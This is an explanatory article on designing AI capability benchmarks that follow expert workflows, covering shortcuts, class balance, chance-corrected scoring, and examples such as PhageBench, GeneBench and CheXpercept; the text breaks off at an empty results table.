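# Designing capability benchmarks that follow expert workflows and control for length and class-balance shortcuts

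## What these benchmarks measure and how a score can mislead

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to test how well an AI system can do something, such as solve mathematics problems, repair software or read medical images. Each item has an input and a question about it. The designers write an answer key, which lists the answer they consider correct for each item, and choose a metric, the rule that turns the system's answers into a score. The metric is often accuracy, the share of items on which the system's answer matches the key. Developers use these scores to compare models, and the scores influence which problems researchers work on next.

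Many benchmarks consist of isolated questions, but some follow the steps of a professional's job. For example, a biologist with an unknown stretch of DNA first asks what it came from, then whether it is clean and complete, and only then what the organism does. A workflow benchmark makes each step a stage with its own questions and answer key. Its designers hope a high score will predict usefulness at work, which a high score on a textbook biology quiz may not.

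### From a score to a skill

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Researchers observe only the answers and the score, and infer from them that a model can reason in several steps.

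A model's capability has to be inferred from its score because it can't be measured directly, as a person's height can with a tape measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows this comparison from the social sciences. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark.

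A benchmark score can understate a model's skill if the test also demands something else. About a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which some models have trouble producing. A score can also overstate skill. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model handles large numbers.

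### Shortcuts

The intended capability is the skill the designers mean to measure. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict the right answer without that skill.

Suppose a benchmark asks whether a lease contains a clause that lets the landlord end it early. The designer collects a hundred real leases without such a clause, none longer than nine pages. To make the positive items, she picks fifty that are nine pages long and adds a page with an early-termination clause to each. Every positive item now has ten pages, and every negative item has fewer. A program that answers yes whenever a lease has ten pages would score 100% without reading a word, so a perfect score is no evidence that a system can read a contract. A system trained on similar items will probably learn this rule. Even a system that has never seen the benchmark may lean towards answering yes for longer leases, since they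 tend to contain more clauses.

Psychologists call this problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for it in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as causal reasoning, moral judgment and law. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answer from counts of single words and word pairs, or from measures of readability. These classifiers cannot reason about law or causation, yet they predicted the right answer well above chance on some benchmarks, though they did no better than guessing on others. Language models did about equally well on the predictable benchmarks and the rest, so the predictable ones were not simply easier.

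Whether language models use these word patterns is less certain. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the scores of 44 models on items that the classifiers got right and items they got wrong. Where word counts predicted the correct answers well, many models did better on the items the classifiers got right, as expected if they relied on the same cues. Some did not, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive. The study shows that current benchmarks contain shortcuts but only suggests that models use them. Even so, a high score is weaker evidence of skill, because the model may have used shortcuts instead.

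### Chance level and class balance

A score means little unless it is compared with the chance level, which is the average accuracy of blind guessing. Chance is 50% with two answer options and 25% with four.

A system can also score well without skill by always giving the most common answer. If 90 of 100 leases lack the clause, a system that always answers "no" scores 90%. Class balance, meaning equal numbers of test items for each label, removes this advantage. With fifty leases of each kind, a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average. But class balance doesn't control for length. If all fifty leases of one kind are long and all fifty of the other are short, a system can still get every answer right from the page count alone.

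Because the chance level depends on the number of options, raw accuracies from different tasks are hard to compare. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 75% on a two-option task and 62.5% on a four-option task both give a kappa of 0.5, because each is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

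### Realistic tasks and protected labels

The designer of a workflow benchmark has to ask whether the tasks resemble what the expert does and, separately, whether a system can produce the correct labels only by doing that work. Pacchiardi and colleagues call resemblance to real-world tasks ecological validity, and freedom from confounding cues internal validity.

The lease test resembles real legal work, since all but one page of the documents is real and a tenant's lawyer would ask the same question of them. However, it fails completely to protect its labels. Suppose another test uses items of exactly 3,000 random words, and the system must report whether the phrase "blue ladder" occurs. Half the items contain the phrase, at a random position. Length and class frequency don't reveal the answer, so the system has to search the text. But the task doesn't resemble a lawyer's work, and a perfect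 score shows only that the system can find a phrase.

Efforts to satisfy one demand can also hurt the other. Trimming every lease to nine pages would remove the length cue but might cut clauses that a lawyer needs to read together. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 129 problems in computational biology, points out that messy historical data may allow several defensible analyses, so a score partly reflects whether the system happened to make the same arbitrary choices as the designer. OpenAI therefore uses simulated data, which means it knows the true answer and can check that plausible but wrong analyses fail. It also reads records of the systems' attempts to look for leaked information and unintended routes to the answer. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems for realism, among other things.

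Fully realistic tasks remain uncommon. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks.

### PhageBench

*PhageBench* (Hou, Long and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether general-purpose language models can interpret phage genomes. It is designed to follow expert workflows and to control for length and class-balance shortcuts.

A phage, or bacteriophage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Phages are the most abundant biological entities on Earth, and doctors are interested in them because some can kill bacteria that antibiotics no longer stop. Sequencing machines read DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for chemical units called bases. A typical phage genome, the phage's complete set of genetic instructions, is about 3,000 to 150,000 bases long. Much of what biologists know about phages comes from samples of seawater,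 soil or gut contents, which contain DNA from many organisms. Software assembles the short sequenced pieces into longer fragments, and someone then has to work out which fragments belong to phages and what those phages do.

PhageBench divides this work into three stages. Screening separates phage DNA from everything else. Quality control checks whether a phage sequence is pure and complete, since assembly can join bacterial DNA to a phage or leave out part of the genome. Phenotype annotation infers which bacteria the phage infects and whether it is virulent or temperate. A virulent phage multiplies at once and kills its host, while a temperate phage can insert its DNA into the host's genome and lie dormant there.

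| Stage | Task | What the model decides | Options | Items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Phage identification | Whether the sequence comes from a phage | 2 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Quality control | Contamination detection | Whether a phage sequence also contains host DNA | 2 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Quality control | Completeness estimation | Complete, high, medium or low quality | 4 | 1,000 | 25% |
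| Phenotype annotation | Lifestyle classification | Virulent or temperate | 2 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Phenotype annotation | Host prediction | Which order, family or genus of bacteria the phage infects | 4 | 1,200 | 25% |

All 5,600 items are multiple-choice questions about a raw sequence of 500 to 50,000 bases, with a median just under 30,000. The lower limit agrees with practice in the field. *Phage quest* (Wendling, Vasse and Wielgoss, 2025), a beginner's guide to phage analysis, recommends discarding fragments shorter than 500 bases. The upper limit excludes the largest phages, whose genomes exceed 200,000 bases.

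Hou and colleagues write that their benchmark mirrors the complete workflow of expert phage analysis, and that they controlled sequence length and class balance "to ensure models cannot rely on statistical biases".

PhageBench resembles expert work mostly in the order and content of its questions. Experts run specialised programs rather than reading tens of thousands of letters of sequence themselves. *Thirteen quick tips for bacteriophage genome annotation* (Zaki, Bouras and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the output of several tools and verifying it by hand. The models in PhageBench had no tools. They received the sequence, the question and an instruction to think step by step.

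PhageBench's answer key comes partly from software. Its completeness and lifestyle labels are from PhageScope, a database of 873,718 phage sequences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *PhageScope* that the program CheckV assigned the completeness grades and another program, Graphage, predicted many of the lifestyles. On those items, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the program's, so a model that gave a different answer for good biological reasons would lose the point.

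### The scores of early 2026

Hou and colleagues tested eight models. The average weights the five tasks equally, so the chance level for the whole benchmark is 40%.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.88% |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.69% |
| LLaMA 4 | 42.60% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 42.27% |
| Qwen3-235b | 41.38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.15% |
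| Random guessing | 40.00% |

Half of the models scored within three points of random guessing. Gemini 3 Flash's average hides large differences between tasks. It scored 70.83% in phage identification (kappa of about 0.42), 62.50% in host prediction (about 0.50), and 32.10% in completeness estimation (about 0.09). Its accuracy in phage identification also differed sharply between phage and non-phage sequences, which an overall figure cannot show.

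Hou and colleagues interpret the better results as genuine pattern recognition, but that interpretation depends on which capability the benchmark is meant to test. In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Flash was asked which family of bacteria a certain phage infects. It estimated that G and C made up 60 to 65% of the sequence (the true figure was 62.82%), noted that such a share is typical of the family Pseudomonadaceae, and chose the right answer. Biologists have long used the same kind of signal. The first programs for finding phage DNA inside bacterial genomes looked for sudden shifts in the share of G and C. Using this signal is legitimate if the intended capability is to name the host from any evidence in the sequence, but it is a shortcut if the model is supposed to find the genes that fit a phage to its host. The accuracy is the same under both definitions, and only the benchmark's designers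 can settle which one applies.

The table covers models from late 2025 and earlier. Hou and colleagues still reported eight models when they published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, and no PhageBench results for newer models appear to have been published. Progress elsewhere in biology suggests that the figures are out of date. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on investigations of real biological data, a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 60.00%, and the leader as of November 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 81.11%. These scores do not predict performance on PhageBench, because those agents can run analysis software and query databases, while a model taking PhageBench has only the letters to work from.

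## Turning a profession's workflow into test tasks

To turn a profession's workflow into a test, designers first find out what practitioners do. They then divide the work into stages that each produce something checkable, choose what evidence a system gets at each stage, and set an answer key. A mistake in the first step matters most, because careful grading is wasted on a test of work that nobody does.

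### Finding out what practitioners do

Licensing boards were turning professional work into test questions long before AI researchers were. To write an examination for nurses or pharmacists, a board usually starts with a practice analysis, a systematic study of what members of the profession do at work. A panel of practitioners lists the tasks, and a much larger sample of practitioners rates how often they perform each one and how important it is. The board uses these ratings to decide how many questions each area gets.

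Interviews are quicker than practice analysis and give more detail. A radiologist can explain why she checks image quality before looking for disease, which a frequency rating can't capture. But one person's account may reflect local habits, and experts tend to leave out steps that have become automatic. Practice analysis is therefore better for deciding which tasks to test, and interviews for working out how a task proceeds.

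*DOLOMITES*, an AI benchmark of professional writing tasks, comes close to a practice analysis. To build it, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues asked 266 experts in 25 fields to each describe two writing tasks they routinely perform, such as drafting a lesson plan or a legal petition. Each description had to give the objective, the procedure, the usual inputs and the expected outputs, in enough detail to teach a novice. Three other experts from the same field rated each task. By their ratings, about 76% of the 519 tasks are likely to be part of an expert's regular work.

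Unlike a practice analysis, Dolomites did not use the ratings to decide how many tasks each field got. Law has 38 tasks and anthropology has 8, partly because the researchers could not recruit enough experts in some fields. An average score on Dolomites therefore doesn't show what share of professional writing a model can handle.

*LifeSciBench* also began with a survey, in which Liu, Ho and colleagues asked practising life scientists which workflows they use most. They grouped the answers into seven workflows, including data analysis, experimental design and scientific communication. Then 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote 750 tasks, and 453 other experts reviewed them. Over 98% of the reviewers agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work. This is good evidence that the included tasks are realistic, but reviewers who judge tasks one by one are unlikely to notice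 what the set omits.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) chose six tasks for *EXPERTLONGBENCH* in discussions with researchers and practitioners, and adapted five more from existing datasets. The tasks range from summarising legal cases to writing clinical notes. Each had to come from a real expert workflow, require expertise both to do and to assess, and allow a well-defined rubric (a list of what a good answer must contain). The rubric requirement makes grading possible, but it excludes work whose quality experts can recognise without being able to itemise it, such as deciding whether a legal case is worth taking.

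*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from job roles, such as project manager and healthcare administrator, and has 106 tasks in web-based office software. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted each task, and human experts questioned, revised or rejected the draft. Experts also carried out every task before it entered the benchmark, which exposes instructions that are unclear or impossible to follow. This method produces long tasks efficiently, but the first description of how the job is done comes from a model.

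### Workflows drafted by a language model

How far a designer can trust such an account depends partly on whether models can reproduce the order in which people work. For their economic study of automation, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) needed the sequence of tasks in hundreds of occupations. The standard US database of occupations lists tasks but not their order, so they had GPT-5-mini arrange them. To check the method, they took 345 business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order, shuffled the steps, and had the model restore the sequence.

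They compared the orderings with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of steps:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of pairs that both orderings place in the same order, and D is the number that they place in opposite orders. Identical orderings have a tau of 1, and a random ordering has a tau of 0 on average.

GPT-5-mini's orderings matched the documented ones with an average tau of 0.53, meaning about 77% of pairs were in the same order. The researchers repeated the test with ten other versions of the prompt. Orderings from different prompts agreed at a tau of 0.79, or about 90% of pairs, so the model was more consistent than it was accurate. All the orderings came from this one model, so the result does not show that different companies' models agree.

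Some of the model's disagreement with practitioners arises because certain steps have no single correct order. One documented process, for example, lists four kinds of deal to evaluate (acquisition, merger, de-merger and divestiture), which could come in any order. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran a second test on computer logs of 215,715 real cases, from traffic fines to hospital care for sepsis. They looked at pairs of steps in which one came first in at least 80% of cases, and the model ordered 79% of these pairs correctly. Many of its errors came from misreading labels. In one log of university travel expenses, it put "Request Payment" first, as if the employee were asking for money. This is actually the second-to-last step, when the finance system requests the transfer.

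A model's draft of a workflow can be wrong in much the same way every time, so getting the same workflow from a reworded prompt is weak evidence that it is right. Someone who does the job would probably spot an error like the misplaced payment request at once, and logs, where they exist, can serve as a further check. Missing steps may be harder to catch, because a reviewer has to remember what isn't there. The study did not test for them, since the researchers always supplied the full list of steps. Models larger and newer than GPT-5-mini may do better.

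### Cutting the work into stages

A workflow stage is useful for testing only if it produces something a grader can check. In PhageBench, every stage ends in a label, such as "virulent" or "temperate". *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) names the required output files in its prompts so that they can be checked automatically. Shi and colleagues divide each office task into weighted checkpoints. A checkpoint may be a record in a database, a required passage in a document, or a report whose quality a language model judges. Separate checkpoints also show partial progress. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% on them but completed only 3.8% of the tasks in full.

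Some of an expert's most important work leaves no separate product. A statistician who notices that a sample is biased may simply analyse the data differently. GeneBench, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests such judgments through their effect on the final answer. In each of its 103 problems in genetics and neighbouring fields, an AI agent receives data files and has to estimate a quantity that would inform a real decision, such as which gene a drug company should pursue.

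*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) measures the length of each problem in decision points. A decision point is a choice that a careful analyst could get right from the data supplied, and where a plausible mistake would change the later analysis or the final answer. Handling files and fine-tuning a method don't count, and closely linked checks that serve a single correction count as one. The problems have between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6. Unlike a stage, a decision point has no question or answer key of its own. An agent that chooses wrongly at one ends up with a wrong final answer.

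One test problem has three decision points and concerns LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease. The data describe 520 people whom researchers invited to a study. The agent has to find which of 60 genetic variants is most strongly associated with LDL, estimate how much each copy of that variant raises it, and estimate the group's average LDL. All the answers refer to LDL levels without medication. Three obstacles in the data complicate a direct comparison of each variant with the laboratory measurements.

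1. Some people take statins, which lower LDL, so their laboratory values are too low. For 100 people, a separate file gives an earlier measurement without treatment. The agent can use this file to learn how to estimate untreated levels for the others who had the laboratory test.
2. Only 235 people came for the laboratory test, and people with high LDL were much more likely to come. On a quick test done at invitation, 76% of the highest-scoring fifth attended, against 15% of the lowest. The agent has to estimate each person's chance of attending and give more weight to attendees who resemble the people who stayed away.
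3. Two of the variants have faulty data that create a misleading association with LDL. The agent has to remove both, and each fails a different standard quality check.

### Choosing the evidence

A task should provide enough evidence to settle the question without giving away the method. In the LDL problem, the prompt defines the three quantities and the answer format. A careful reader can infer what needs correcting from the words "untreated" LDL "in the invited cohort", but the prompt doesn't explain how to make the corrections or mention the faulty variants. The agent has general statistical software but no specialised genetics tools or internet access.

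Benchmarks differ in how much material they supply with each task. Liu and colleagues attach files to about half of their tasks and let models browse the web, as a scientist could. For Dolomites, a language model drafted concrete examples from web documents, and the expert who had described the task then corrected them. PhageBench supplies only the DNA sequence. These choices partly determine whether a score reflects skill at finding information, as it does with web access, or what a model can work out without tools.

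Cyrillus Tan of the New York Genome Center, who reviewed problems for the later GeneBench-Pro, points out in OpenAI's announcement that different wording can greatly affect which analyses appear permissible. The GeneBench-Pro prompts also include false statements that the data came from a real experiment and that the grade depends partly on the quality of the reasoning. The data are simulated, and the grading program checks only the final values. These statements are presumably meant to discourage shortcuts, since the same prompts forbid them.

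### Setting the answer key

For open-ended writing, the answer key is usually a rubric. Liu and colleagues use an average of 25 criteria per task, and a response passes if it earns 70% of the points. Good rubrics take a long time to write. Ruan and colleagues report that experts spent more than ten hours on the one for legal case summaries. A rubric allows partial credit, but a grader has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion. In ExpertLongBench, GPT-4o does this by comparing the model's answer with an expert's.

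Li and Ho avoid such judgments by grading numbers. In the LDL problem, the correct answers are variant 42, an effect of 9.96 mg/dL per copy and an average of 123.09 mg/dL. To pass, an agent must name the right variant and come within 0.40 of the effect and 1.00 of the average.

Li and Ho simulated data in which each copy of variant 42 raises LDL by 10.8 mg/dL, but the right analysis of this sample gives an effect of 9.96. Agents are graded against 9.96, so one that somehow reported 10.8 would fail. This is sensible because the test is about analysing the data, and the exact simulated value can't be recovered from the data.

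This is one of eight design constraints that Li and Ho set for their problems.

| Constraint | What it requires | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable target | The key is the value that a correct analysis of the supplied data gives | Correct analyses fail because of chance variation |
| Unique answer | The data rule out every approach but one | Agents have to guess which method the designer prefers |
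| Clear separation | Plausible wrong analyses give clearly different answers | Passing depends on how wide the tolerance is |
| Minimal prompt | The prompt defines the question and the format but gives no hint of the method | The task tests obedience, or the question is ambiguous |
| Robust quality control | Any reasonable cut-off for excluding bad data gives the same result | The score reflects an arbitrary cut-off |
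| Simulated data | The designers control every feature of the data | Difficulty and correctness are hard to calibrate |
| Multi-stage inference | Early choices change the final answer | The problem tests only a fragment of an analysis |
| Established methods | The correct solution uses well-supported methods | Success depends on the designer's own inventions |

### Checking that wrong analyses fail

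Li and Ho run ablations to check for clear separation. They do the correct analysis, repeat it with a step missing or done in a plausible but wrong way, and compare the results with the key. These are some of their results for the LDL problem.

| Analysis | Effect (mg/dL) | Average LDL (mg/dL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 9.96 | 123.09 | Pass |
| Age, sex and body mass index left out when estimating untreated LDL | 10.27 | 123.36 | Pass |
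| Laboratory values used as they are, with no reweighting | 4.56 | 110.48 | Fail |
| Untreated LDL estimated correctly, but no reweighting | 8.28 | 129.65 | Fail |
| 30 mg/dL added for everyone who reports taking statins, with no reweighting | 4.77 | 123.12 | Fail |
| No adjustment for age, sex, body mass index or ancestry in the final step | 10.63 | 123.09 | Fail |

Variant 42 comes first in all of these analyses. If the agent skips the quality checks, the faulty variant 18 comes first instead, with an apparent effect of 13.23. If it checks only for missing data, variant 19 comes first.

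The analysis that adds 30 mg/dL for statin users shows why the answer key has several parts. Its errors nearly cancel out in the average, so a test that graded only the average would have passed it, even though its estimate of the effect is less than half the correct value.

The tolerance of 0.40 falls between the largest error in the effect among passing analyses, 0.32, and the smallest among failing ones, 0.67, so the margins are not especially wide. The failing analysis closest to the tolerance leaves out the adjustments for age, sex, body mass index and ancestry in the final step. Geneticists normally make these adjustments, but in this simulation none of those factors influences who carries variant 42. Leaving them out therefore mainly adds random error, and a statistician could arguably defend doing so. Even when an ablation shows that an analysis gives a different number, the designers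 still have to judge whether it deserves to fail.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 25.0% on GeneBench, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which ran in a separate set-up, reached 33.2%. The older GPT-5 scored 3.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model from another company, scored 11.2%. Li and Ho did not report results for Anthropic's models, citing restrictions in Anthropic's terms of service. They estimate that a human expert would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical problem. GPT-5.5 solved the LDL problem in 42.4% of its attempts but never solved 41.7% of the benchmark's problems.

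The number of decision points explains only a little of this difficulty. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the number of decision points and the pass rate was −0.22, where −1 would mean that problems with more decision points always had lower pass rates. GPT-5.5 solved one problem with three decision points in every attempt and another with seven in half of its attempts, but it never solved several problems with four.

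Li and Ho also read the models' accounts of their reasoning. In most failures, the agent identified a warning sign but did not adjust the analysis for it. In one problem, clusters of mutations in tumour samples distort the result. GPT-5.4 tried removing the clusters, which changed the estimate, but then kept them, whereas GPT-5.5 removed them. In another problem, GPT-5.4 corrected the wrong sign of a variant's effect and used the correction in its calculations, but reported the uncorrected direction as its answer.

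This gap between noticing and acting is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is limited to a manual reading of the models' own accounts, which may not describe what they did. The pass rates can't confirm it either, because an agent that gets six of seven decisions right fails just like an agent that gets the first one wrong. Li and Ho acknowledge this limitation and suggest scoring individual stages in future.

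### GeneBench-Pro and outside review

In June 2026, Li and Ho (2026) presented *GeneBench-Pro*, a harder version with 129 problems. They added 29 problems, substantially redesigned 54 and withdrew three because of fatal flaws. GPT-5.5's pass rate fell to 12.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 28.7%, or 31.5% in Pro mode, and the best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 16.0%. OpenAI expected at the time that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so the June scores are probably out of date.

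For the new version, eleven outside experts also examined 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two of them. In April, Li and Ho had written that their ablations verified a single defensible answer for every problem, but the reviewers' findings suggest that ablations alone can't guarantee this. In one problem, the key came from a faulty version of a standard method for measuring how far two traits share genetic causes, so an agent that used the method properly could have failed. In another, about ancestry, the grading program would have rejected a sound analysis that carried the uncertainty in the data through to the result. Li and Ho corrected the first key and changed the second to accept both approaches.

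Designers are unlikely to find such errors through ablations, because an ablation starts from their own idea of the correct analysis. A reviewer who would have solved the problem differently is more likely to notice them. The other 47 problems in GeneBench-Pro had no outside review.

### Sound alternative routes

The ancestry problem illustrates a general objection to workflow benchmarks. Experts often do the same job in different ways, and a test built around one workflow may fail a system for using another valid one. This becomes more likely as the workflow gets longer. Suppose a competent analyst has an 80% chance of agreeing with the designer at each of six decisions, and any disagreement changes the answer. She would pass only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), even if she made no mistakes. Li and Ho argue that long biology benchmarks built on real data may look difficult partly for this reason.

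Designers can avoid the problem by prescribing the method. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) specifies statistical filters in some tasks and counts it as a failure when agents substitute their own. This is fair, but it tests an agent's ability to follow a method more than its ability to choose one.

Li and Ho grade only the final answer and build the data so that defensible choices lead to nearly the same result. In the LDL problem, an agent can still pass if it ignores self-reported statin use when estimating untreated LDL or leaves extreme weights untrimmed. By contrast, some LifeSciBench rubric criteria require particular reasoning steps, so a sound answer reached another way may lose points unless the rubric's writer allowed for it.

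Endpoint grading works well for the choices that designers anticipate. It doesn't help when two sound methods give different numbers, and it doesn't show whether an agent reached the right number by a flawed method. Li and Ho rely on the ablations and on reading records of the agents' attempts to catch such cases. Their solution seems the best available for quantitative work, provided that outside experts first try to find faults in the answer key. It is less useful for a legal brief or a treatment plan, which may not have a single numerical answer.

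### Simulated and real data

Simulated data make it much easier to design tasks in which different sound approaches lead to the same answer, because designers can widen the gap between right and wrong answers. They can also be confident that no published paper contains the answer.

Knowing the structure of the data also lets test designers edit the data so that the right answer changes in an exactly known way. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) includes tests of this kind on four public GeneBench-Pro problems, with edits such as swapping cases and controls. An agent that analyses the data should change its answer to match. With published data, even the original answer key may be doubtful. The researchers dropped four candidate questions because the data did not support the official answer. In one of them, two types of lung cell were tied for expression of the ACE2 gene.

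Li and Ho acknowledge that their simulated problems don't reproduce the scale, documentation gaps or peculiarities of real studies. Another difference may be that designers usually plant an anomaly in simulated data for a reason, so an agent does well to treat most oddities as clues. Real data contain many oddities that don't matter, and an agent with the same habit might correct things that need no correction. GeneBench includes some traps of this kind, but only ones its designers thought of. In one problem, GPT-5.4 adjusted for 20 measures of ancestry where two were enough, and its estimate of how strongly genes influence cortisol levels came out at 0.12, while GPT-5.5's was close to the correct value at 0.40.

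OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI chose raw data because the charts and images selected for scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous results that scientists deal with every day.

Simulated data are better for testing whether an agent can complete a long analysis, because designers can more easily tell a mistake from a difference of opinion. Testing how useful the agent would be in a laboratory also requires real data, for which the correct answers are less certain. For example, PhageBench includes real sequences, but software predicted some of their labels.

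## Linking the stages and scoring the chain

In a real workflow, each step uses the results of earlier ones. A biologist who mistakes bacterial DNA for a phage may then estimate how complete the phage is and predict which bacteria it infects, and both answers will be worthless. A benchmark can show how much such errors affect later steps only if it links the stages. PhageBench has separate items for each stage, CheXpercept carries one case through a fixed sequence, and OmicsBench arranges dependent subtasks in a graph.

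### Separate items for each stage

Hou and colleagues gave each of PhageBench's five tasks its own set of questions, and no answer from one task is used in the next. They even state in the contamination question that the sequence is phage-associated, which screening is supposed to determine. Outside the completeness task, all the phage sequences come from complete genomes, so a model never has to predict the host of a fragment that quality control should have flagged.

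PhageBench therefore tests individual tasks from a workflow but not the workflow as a chain. For example, Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 10% of plasmids as non-phage DNA. (Plasmids are small DNA molecules that bacteria carry alongside their main genome.) In a laboratory, the other 90% would go on to quality control and host prediction as supposed phages. PhageBench's later tasks contain no such mistakes, so their scores don't measure how the model would handle them.

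Separate items do have advantages. A model that is bad at screening can still score well on host prediction, and the designers can balance the classes in each task independently. Balancing is harder in a linked test because the cases at one stage also have to suit the next.

### One case through a fixed sequence

*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether AI models can read chest X-rays the way a radiologist does. The benchmark covers seven kinds of lesion, or visible abnormality, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. A model can go through up to four stages with the same X-ray.

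1. **Detection.** The model says whether a particular lesion is visible.
2. **Contour evaluation.** The model sees an outline of the lesion drawn over the X-ray and says whether it needs major revision.
3. **Contour revision.** The model picks the points where the outline should expand and those where it should shrink, then chooses the corrected outline from four candidates.
4. **Attribute extraction.** The model reports how many lung zones the lesion occupies, where it is, how much of the lung it covers and how the two lungs compare.

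Each X-ray follows one of three paths. If the lesion is absent, the sequence ends after stage 1. If the lesion is present and the outline is accurate, the sequence skips stage 3. If the outline is faulty, the sequence includes all four stages. Choi and colleagues used 100 X-rays for each lesion on each path, for a total of 2,100 X-rays and 10,400 questions. The one exception is an enlarged heart, which has no stage 4 because the attributes apply only to the lungs.

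This design shows how many cases a model completes without a mistake and where it first goes wrong, but it shows less about the consequences of a mistake. The answer key determines which questions follow, so a model that reports pneumonia in a healthy lung loses the mark for stage 1 and never goes on to describe the supposed lesion. Likewise, stage 4 uses the correct outline whichever one the model chose at stage 3.

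### A graph of dependent subtasks

Shaked and Nagisetty, who released OmicsBench in October 2026, built its 97 tasks from published biological studies and divided them into 662 subtasks. Each task is a graph in which an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second depends on the answer to the first. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time in a single session and can still use its earlier files and reasoning, so a faulty gene list can spoil a later analysis.

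One task uses data from human kidney cells. The agent first identifies the genes that are unusually active or inactive in a rare type of cell. Three subtasks depend on this result, including one on the proteins that switch genes on and off in these cells. A fifth subtask depends on one of those three. Because many dependency graphs branch like this, the median task has seven subtasks but its longest dependent chain has only three.

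An arrow in the graph doesn't guarantee that an error will carry forward. In the kidney task, the second subtask names the four genes that the agent has to classify, so an agent with the wrong gene list from the first subtask could still get the second one right.

Designers can check whether a later stage really depends on earlier ones. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) test agents on chains of up to 20 subtasks that involve requests to simulated web services. Where a later subtask is meant to depend on an earlier one, they run the correct solution to the last subtask without the earlier ones, and accept the chain only if this fails. If it succeeded, an agent could pass without doing the earlier work.

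### End-to-end and oracle-passed scoring

Choi and colleagues score each model in two ways. In end-to-end scoring, a failure at one stage also counts as a failure at every later stage of the same case. In oracle-passed scoring, the researchers replace each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one before asking the next question. An oracle here is a source of correct answers.

Let r_ij be 1 if the model passes stage j of case i, and 0 if it fails. The end-to-end score at stage k is

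$$E_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i}\prod_{j \le k} r_{ij}$$

Here n_k is the number of cases that include stage k, and the product covers the stages on that case's path up to k. The product is 1 only if the model has passed all of them. The oracle-passed score is

$$O_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i} r^{*}_{ik}$$

where r*_ik is 1 if the model passes stage k when the conversation contains the right answers to all the earlier stages.

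Suppose a workflow has four stages, and a model passes each one 90% of the time given that it has passed the earlier ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 900 survive the first stage, 810 the second, 729 the third and about 656 the fourth. The end-to-end score at the last stage is therefore 65.6%, or 0.9⁴. This calculation uses the chain rule of probability:

$$P(\text{all four}) = P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(3 \mid 1,2)\,P(4 \mid 1,2,3)$$

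The vertical bar means "given success at". The rule is exact however the stages are related, because each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages.

The oracle-passed score at stage 4 can differ from 90% because it also includes the 271 cases in which the model made an earlier mistake. These cases may be harder. If the model passes stage 4 in only half of them after the earlier mistakes are corrected, its oracle-passed score is 79.2%.

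End-to-end scores are closer to what a hospital would care about if it planned to let a system work unsupervised. Oracle-passed scores are more useful for finding which stage a developer should improve and for predicting how a system would do with an expert checking each step.

### Where the chest X-ray models fail

Choi and colleagues tested 14 models. To pass stage 3 or 4, a model has to answer all of that stage's questions correctly. The table gives scores in per cent, with averages calculated from the individual results.

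| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 end-to-end | Stage 2 oracle-passed | Stage 3 end-to-end | Stage 3 oracle-passed | Stage 4 end-to-end | Stage 4 oracle-passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
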